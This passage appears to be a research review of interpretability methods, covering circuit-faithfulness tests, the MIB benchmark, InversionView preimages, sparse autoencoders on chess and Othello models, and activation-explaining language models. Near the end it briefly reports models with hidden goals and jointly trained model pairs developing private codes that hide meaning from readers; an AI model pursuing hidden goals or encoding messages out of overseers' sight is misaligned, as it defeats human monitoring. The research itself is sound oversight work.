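The other problem Mueller raises is that the last step in a chain of causes may not depend on the first. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker (A), the hiker ducks (B), and the hiker survives (C). The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. The same pattern occurs when B = A and C = 1 − A + B, with A = 1. Ablating B lowers C from 1 to 0, but ablating A also sets B to 0, so C remains 1. In a transformer, this can happen when one component writes something into the residual stream and a later component cancels it.

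Researchers who keep only the components that affect the final output will therefore lose some of the steps that explain how those components arise. Mueller found an example in a published circuit of sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M, a small language model. One feature that helps the model continue number sequences had no inputs in the circuit. Mueller then searched for what affected that feature instead of the model's output. The new circuit had a chain leading from features for single numbers to features for lists of numbers, and then to features for increasing sequences.

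Mueller does not recommend giving up counterfactuals, since researchers can intervene on a network far more freely than on a patient or an economy. The paper's main advice is to:

- read each edge as a local relationship, and not assume that effects carry along a chain;
- keep some components that affect only later components;
- switch components on when they are inactive, as well as ablating them when they are active;
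- use varied data, and evaluate circuits on data that differ from those used to find them.

Switching components on works for the OR example because, if both inputs start at 0, turning on either one changes B from 0 to 1. It fails for an AND, where B needs both inputs, but ordinary ablation finds those inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which cites Mueller, combines the two searches. It classifies edges that only ablation finds as parts of AND gates, edges that only switching on finds as parts of OR gates, and edges that both find as additive.

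Mueller acknowledged that in 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. In these models, the effects of several components usually add up, and each component has a measurable effect of its own. Chen and colleagues report a finding relevant to this gap, that language models contain OR gates, which typically join backup paths for the same function. However, their classification depends on using comparable thresholds for the two searches. A mismatch can make an additive edge look like part of an OR gate.

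### How redundancy affects the third-prize tests

The OR example causes trouble for the three ideal properties themselves. There are two sensible candidates for the circuit that turns B on.

| Candidate circuit | B with the candidate alone | B with the candidate removed | Effect of removing one component from the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ only | 1 | 1 | B falls to 0 |
| A₁ and A₂ | 1 | 0 | none |

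The first candidate preserves the behaviour and is minimal, but it doesn't localise the behaviour, because A₂ can still produce it. The second preserves and localises the behaviour but isn't minimal, because either component can be removed without losing the behaviour. No circuit here has all three properties. A discovered circuit may therefore fail one of the tests by Shi et al. because the model has redundant components, rather than because the researchers who found it made a mistake.

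The minimality test is the most vulnerable because it removes one edge at a time. Some of the "unnecessary" IOI edges may belong to backup heads that are part of the real mechanism. Shi et al. also removed edges cumulatively, which shows that a whole group can be removed without hurting performance, but not that the group is inactive in the full model. The test also measures only the final score, so the boulder in the hiker example would count as unnecessary.

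The independence and partial necessity tests are safer because they remove the whole circuit at once. If a circuit leaves out A₂, the rest of the model still performs the task, and the independence test can detect this. The IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits fail the independence test, which could mean that they leave out a component like A₂, though many small omissions would produce the same result. The equivalence and sufficiency tests would miss the omission, because A₁ alone would pass both.

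### Standardised evaluation

Shi et al. later published their paper at the main NeurIPS conference in 2024, with a software package for running the tests. Mueller worked on the evaluation problem with a larger group, whose paper *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark at ICML 2025. *MIB* cites both workshop papers and describes the third-prize paper as an attempt to find out whether circuits are "sensible data structures at all".

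One track of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. It has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers submit their circuits for scoring on a private test set. For IOI, this set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

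Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over the alternative, N is the full model, C is the circuit and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If these preferences are 3 for the full model, 2 for the circuit and −1 for the ablated model, f is 3/4. They measure f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot it against size. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between this curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best. A second metric, the area under the curve, rewards methods that find components that help performance.

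They also trained a model with a known IOI circuit, an idea taken from *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), which was also accepted at the workshop. *InterpBench* trains transformers to follow a chosen algorithm while preventing components that don't implement it from affecting the output. The resulting models are more realistic than Tracr's, and their circuits are still known. The last column below gives the chance that a method ranks a true circuit edge above a false one, so higher is better there.

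| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: ARC Challenge, Llama 3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

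EAP-IG-inputs, the method that Hanna et al. had presented at the 2024 workshop, did best on average. Surprisingly, EAP (second row), which only approximates the effect of patching each edge, beat the exact calculation on Qwen and on the known circuit, where exact patching did worse than chance. This may be because Mueller and colleagues ran the exact method on fewer examples, since it is slow. They also cite Mueller's 2024 argument that measuring the effects of edges one at a time can mispredict the effect of removing many together. But a method that jointly learns which edges to keep wasn't the best either, so it's unclear from the benchmark how much this matters.

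Information flow routes, which link components with similar vectors without using interventions, ranked the known circuit's edges as well as EAP-IG-inputs did. But on ARC Challenge, they were no better than random circuits.

The other track tests whether researchers can find a variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition, inside a model's activations. Methods that learn from labelled examples did best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than the raw activation entries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a community competition on the same benchmark, where non-linear methods substantially improved results on this track.

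### Doubts about faithfulness in 2026

The benchmark sets one way to measure faithfulness, but several 2026 papers show how much the score depends on that choice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that changing the order of the two names in IOI sentences moved the faithfulness of each of four GPT-2 circuits by 0.32 to 0.45. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which cites uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso on poor generalisation, warns that many studies keep every outgoing connection of a chosen component. The circuit can then use connections that the discovery method never selected, which inflates its score.

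A toolkit from July, *CircuitKIT* (2026), responds by reporting six kinds of evidence, including stability across data samples and a comparison with random circuits.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ask whether faithfulness scores can at least identify the better of two circuits of equal size. For most tasks, the better circuit is the one that agrees more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. The worse circuit scored as more faithful in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four discovery methods produced the circuits.

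Some of these errors are trivial. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made rival circuits by swapping components in and out of published ones. When the faithfulness score ranked a published IOI circuit and a rival in the wrong order, the average gap in agreement was 0.33 percentage points, or one answer in 300. Their standard for "better" is also open to dispute, because they measure agreement while replacing signals outside the circuit, as the faithfulness score does.

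The choice of replacement makes a difference that noise can't explain. On the greater-than task, faithfulness scores misranked 4.4% of pairs of rival circuits when the replacements were activations from other prompts, and 53.4% when they were zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit ranked higher agreed with the model less often than its rival, by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

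Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the altered inputs that the remaining components receive. They restored some of the full model's signals in 100 persistent misrankings, which reversed 96 of them. Because they selected those cases, the 96% doesn't apply to misrankings in general, but it is good evidence that the replacement signals can determine which circuit ranks higher.

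## Reading and decomposing activations

A circuit shows which components affect a behaviour, but not what information passes between them. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, patching a head can show that the head matters without showing whether it passes on a name, the name's position or both. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from an activation, but they have to think of the property first. The second-prize paper presents a method that doesn't require this, and the honorable mention on board games tests another, the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

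### Preimages

*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) interprets an activation by examining the inputs that produce nearly the same activation. If "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" produce the same activation at some point in the model, that activation can't contain anything about leave or dogs. If all sentences about John produce it and no others do, it encodes only that the subject is John.

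Exact matches are rare, so the definition allows some tolerance. Let z be the activation under study, f(x) the activation that an input x produces at the same place, and D a measure of distance. The preimage of z is

B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε},

where the researcher chooses the threshold ε. For the smallest models, D is the length of f(x) − z divided by the length of z, and ε is 0.1. The preimage then contains every input whose activation differs from z by at most 10% of z's length.

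There are usually too many inputs to check one by one, so Huang and colleagues train a second model, the decoder, to propose likely members. They run many inputs through the original model and save the activations. The decoder receives an activation, with a label for where it came from, and learns to generate the input token by token. This training favours the exact original input, so they add randomness when sampling to get more varied proposals.

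Huang and colleagues then run every input the decoder proposes through the original model and measure how far the resulting activation is from z. This removes inputs that don't belong in the preimage, however bad the decoder is. Inputs that belong there but that the decoder never proposes are harder to detect. If the decoder only proposed sentences about John at work, the activation would seem to encode work. For eight activations from a small addition model, they checked all 810,000 possible inputs and found that the decoder gave no member of the preimage an unusually low probability. Nobody can check every possible input for ordinary text, so researchers have to write inputs that contradict their reading of the activation and confirm that these fall outside the preimage.

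Finally, a person compares the samples. The activation keeps what the inputs in the preimage share and discards what varies among them.

### A model that counts letters

The simplest case is a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, the number of times "v" appears before the bar. It answers correctly on 99.53% of test inputs. The table shows what Huang and colleagues read from an input in which the target letter, "g", appears three times.

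| Place in the model | What inputs in the preimage share | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| "g" after the bar, after the first attention layer | target letter "g", three or four occurrences | exact count, other letters, order |
| Same position, after the first feed-forward network | target letter "g", exactly three occurrences | other letters, order |
| Colon, output of the second attention layer | three occurrences | mostly, the target letter itself |

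The feed-forward network makes the count easier to read. In another example, the target letter appears seven times. Before the feed-forward network, some inputs with eight occurrences are 0.065 from the activation, well inside the threshold. After it, the nearest such input shown is 0.158 away.

This suggests a simple algorithm in which the first head collects the earlier occurrences of the letter, the feed-forward network separates the possible counts, and the second head copies the count to the colon, where the model gives its answer. Huang and colleagues tested this by patching in activations from an input with one letter changed. Patching either head's output at the expected position accounted for the whole change in the prediction. Patching the other as well added almost nothing, as expected if the first head affects the answer through the second.

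They then patched from inputs that could differ in every way, including length, and found that the positions of the tokens also mattered. Longer strings tend to contain more of the target letter, so the model uses length as a rough clue. The first test could not have revealed this because its two inputs always had the same length.

### Names, sums and facts

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the readings agreed with the 2022 analysis by Wang and colleagues for 23 of the circuit's 26 heads. For example, all the inputs in one preimage for a "name mover" head had "Justin" as the person receiving the object. Wang and colleagues had suggested that two of the other three heads copy the position of a repeated name, but the samples share the name itself. The third, head 5.9, seemed to carry almost no information. That reading is unreliable because the decoder had learned only from IOI sentences. If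 the head signals "this is an IOI sentence", the samples would not reveal it, since they all have that property.

The addition model, which adds three-digit numbers with 98.01% accuracy, is the most convincing case. The preimages showed how it finds the first digit of the answer. Three heads carry the hundreds digits and a fourth carries the tens digits, but no path reliably brings in the ones digits. The ones digits affect the first digit only when the tens digits add up to 9, as in 251 + 349, where a carry from the ones passes through the tens to the hundreds. All of the model's mistakes are on sums of this kind, where its test accuracy is 80.06%. About one sum in ten is of this kind, so the 19.94% error rate on them accounts for the model's overall error rate of 1.99%.

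Huang and colleagues also examined 25 attention heads in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on prompts about facts. Some heads carried the relation, such as "developed by", and others carried something about the subject, such as a connection with the Czech Republic. One head passed on "related to audio" in a prompt about ownership. They present the GPT-2 XL study as preliminary and do not fully explain how the model recalls a fact.

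The reading depends on the threshold ε. For one head in the addition model and the sum 550 + 737, a very small ε gives "5 and then 7 in the hundreds places". Above 0.009, the two digits can swap places, and above 0.073, the 7 can also be a 6. Huang and colleagues argue that such readings differ only in detail. That is true here, but a very small ε can also mislead. At the plus sign in another sum, the closest samples all share the first two digits of the first number, but no two inputs produce activations more than 0.0184 apart, and replacing the activation with its average has almost no effect on the output. A reading can also miss information that the model uses, since a later layer could amplify a difference that is small under D.

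Larger models are also harder for the decoder. On average, 88.6% of its samples landed within 0.1 of the target for addition, 67.7% for counting, 58.0% for IOI and 36.0% for GPT-2 XL. For GPT-2 XL, training took nearly a day on four A100 graphics processors, and sampling for 200 prompts took about nine hours more. A person or a model then has to read the samples. When Claude 3, an Anthropic model, did this for addition, it found the main information in almost all cases, though its descriptions were wordy and had some errors. Huang and colleagues later published the paper at the main NeurIPS conference in 2024.

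### Sparse autoencoders on chess and Othello

An SAE describes an activation as a sum of reusable parts instead of a set of inputs. For an activation x, the standard version computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The entries of f(x) say how strongly each feature is active, the columns of W_d are the feature directions, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimise the average of

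‖x − x̂‖₂ + λ‖f(x)‖₁.

The first term is the length of the error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, and a larger λ pushes more of them to 0. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

Nobody has a list of the right features for ordinary text to check an SAE against. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses models trained on the move lists of chess and Othello games. The chess model never sees a board, but its next move is legal 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the position from its activations. A program can work out the same position from the moves, which gives known answers for 768 yes-or-no properties in chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 in Othello.

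The SAEs had 4,096 or 8,192 features for activations of 512 numbers. A feature counts as "on" when its value exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. Its precision for a property is how often the property is true when the feature is on, and its recall is how often the feature is on when the property is true. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

*Coverage* is the best F1 that any single feature achieves for each property, averaged over the properties. *Board reconstruction* uses only features that predict a property with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 training games. It marks a property as present if any of that property's features is on, then averages the F1 of the resulting boards over 1,000 other games.

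Suppose that there are 100 positions and three properties, each true in 40 of them.

| Property | Features | Precision | Recall | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight on f3 | one, on in exactly those 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pawn on e4 | two, each on in a different 20 of the 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Rook on d1 | one, on in those 40 and 20 others | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 |

Coverage is (1 + 0.67 + 0.8)/3, or 0.82. For reconstruction, the two pawn features together detect every pawn, but the rook feature is too imprecise to use. If the features behave the same way in new games, a board with all three pieces has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8. A board with only the knight and the pawn has an F1 of 1, so the two boards average 0.9.

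The best actual scores were these:

| Game and metric | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The random-weight scores show that the SAEs captured something the models had learned. Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many features respond to combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Most of the board is therefore recoverable from the SAEs, but not as one feature per piece and square.

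Because the SAEs score below the probes, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that SAEs miss some of the information in the model. However, the probes have an advantage because they are trained on the correct answers, unlike the SAEs. The size of the gap is also uncertain. An appendix gives lower chess scores, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. The reconstruction formula, as written, also picks the best cut-off for each test board separately, which favours the SAE.

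Results for strategic properties varied more. For a fork (one piece attacking two others), reconstruction was only 0.13, but the linear probe also reached only 0.68, so the model may not represent forks clearly. For "still has a queen", the SAE scored 0.97, but an SAE on the random-weight model scored 0.95, probably because the length of the game predicts the answer.

The paper's other contribution is *p-annealing*, a change to the penalty in the loss. The ideal penalty would count the active features, but a count provides no gradient for training. Summing their strengths instead provides one, but it makes the SAE underestimate the strengths, because lowering one from 4 to 3.9 reduces the penalty. It also doesn't favour one feature at strength 4 over two at strength 2, since both sum to 4. Karvonen and colleagues raise each strength to a power p before summing. At p = 0.2, the penalty is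 1.32 for the single feature and 2.30 for the pair. Training that starts with a low p tends to get stuck in a poor solution, so they start at 1 and lower p gradually to 0.2, adjusting λ to keep the penalty's overall size steady.

SAEs trained this way had coverage close to that of gated SAEs, which compute separately which features are on and how strong they are. Gated SAEs preserved the chess model's predictions better, but they need 50% more computation per pass. SAEs with 8,192 features beat those with 4,096 on the new metrics, although the two sizes did equally well on the older measures of sparsity and preserved predictions.

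### SAEs against simpler methods

Kissane et al. had applied SAEs to attention layers. Feed-forward layers need a different approach because an SAE feature there typically combines many neurons, each with its own non-linear response. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders, which predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input through a wider layer with few active features. Researchers can trace a circuit through a transcoder because it imitates the computation between two activations, rather than rebuilding the activation it receives as an SAE does. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

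When researchers compared SAEs with simpler methods in 2025, as the workshop's organisers had urged, the results were mostly discouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested SAEs on classification with little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. SAE-based probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAEs lower priority. In its own tests, ordinary linear probes had detected harmful intent in prompts better than SAE-based ones, particularly in prompts unlike those used in training.

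Karvonen and Can Rager, another author of the board-game paper, also led *SAEBench* (2025), which extended the evaluation to ordinary language models. Its tests include removing unwanted knowledge, separating related attributes and "feature absorption", in which a general feature such as "starts with S" stays off for a word like "short" because a more specific feature already covers it. Using one feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty, so training encourages absorption. Better scores on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on the practical tests, which supports the board-game paper's case for testing against known answers. By May 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* had examined the benchmarks themselves.

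The best defence of SAEs is that these comparisons use concepts that somebody had already named. A probe for "knight on f3" needs labelled examples. Karvonen and colleagues found a feature that responds to a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, which the SAE had learned without labels. This is a good reason to use SAEs for exploration, but it doesn't help someone who already knows what to detect and has labels for it.

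Researchers also disagree about what interpretability is for. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the 2026 workshop around a debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches". On the pragmatic view, a method should beat simpler ones at a useful task, which SAEs often don't. The ambitious aim is to understand the model's whole computation. The coverage gap is a more serious problem for that aim, while losing to a probe is less of one because a probe for one property explains little of the rest.

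Researchers still use SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a "valuable tool" and presents preliminary work on a turn-averaged version. Othello models also remain useful. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which cites the board-game paper, uses one to study how to detect rule violations.

### Turning activations into text

*InverseScope*, presented at ICML 2026, is a direct successor to InversionView. It cites InversionView and also generates inputs with nearby activations. Its main aim is to make sampling more efficient for larger models.

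Other researchers train a language model to describe an activation in words. *Activation Oracles*, which extends an earlier method called LatentQA, trains models to answer questions about activations. These models uncovered hidden goals in other models without being trained specifically to do so. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tried them on several safety tasks, got little use out of them and found it very difficult to tell how well they worked.

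In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) combine readable text with the SAE's training goal of reconstruction. They train one language model to turn an activation h into an explanation and another to turn the explanation back into an activation ĥ, minimizing ‖h − ĥ‖². The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, up from 30% to 40% after initial training on text summaries.

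This goal doesn't require the explanation to be true. InversionView runs each proposed input through the original model, but here the only check is whether the second model can reconstruct the activation from the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explanations may name a king who isn't mentioned in the input text, though usually one from the right dynasty. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a synthetic test with known answers in which jointly trained pairs of models consistently developed private codes, where the reconstruction depended on false wording. Explanations from a similar system by Chalnev, discussed in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

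A true explanation may also repeat what was in the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) measured how well a trained model could reconstruct the input text from Llama 3's activations, using BLEU, which scores overlap in wording from 0 to 100. The score was 95.46 with all the activations and at most 13.34 with a single one. A system with access to all the activations could therefore answer many questions by recovering the prompt, without revealing anything about how Llama 3 processed it.

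For these reasons, an explanation is more useful as a lead to investigate than as a finding. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations suggested that the model had assumed the user was a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then checked the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English paired with responses still in the original language.
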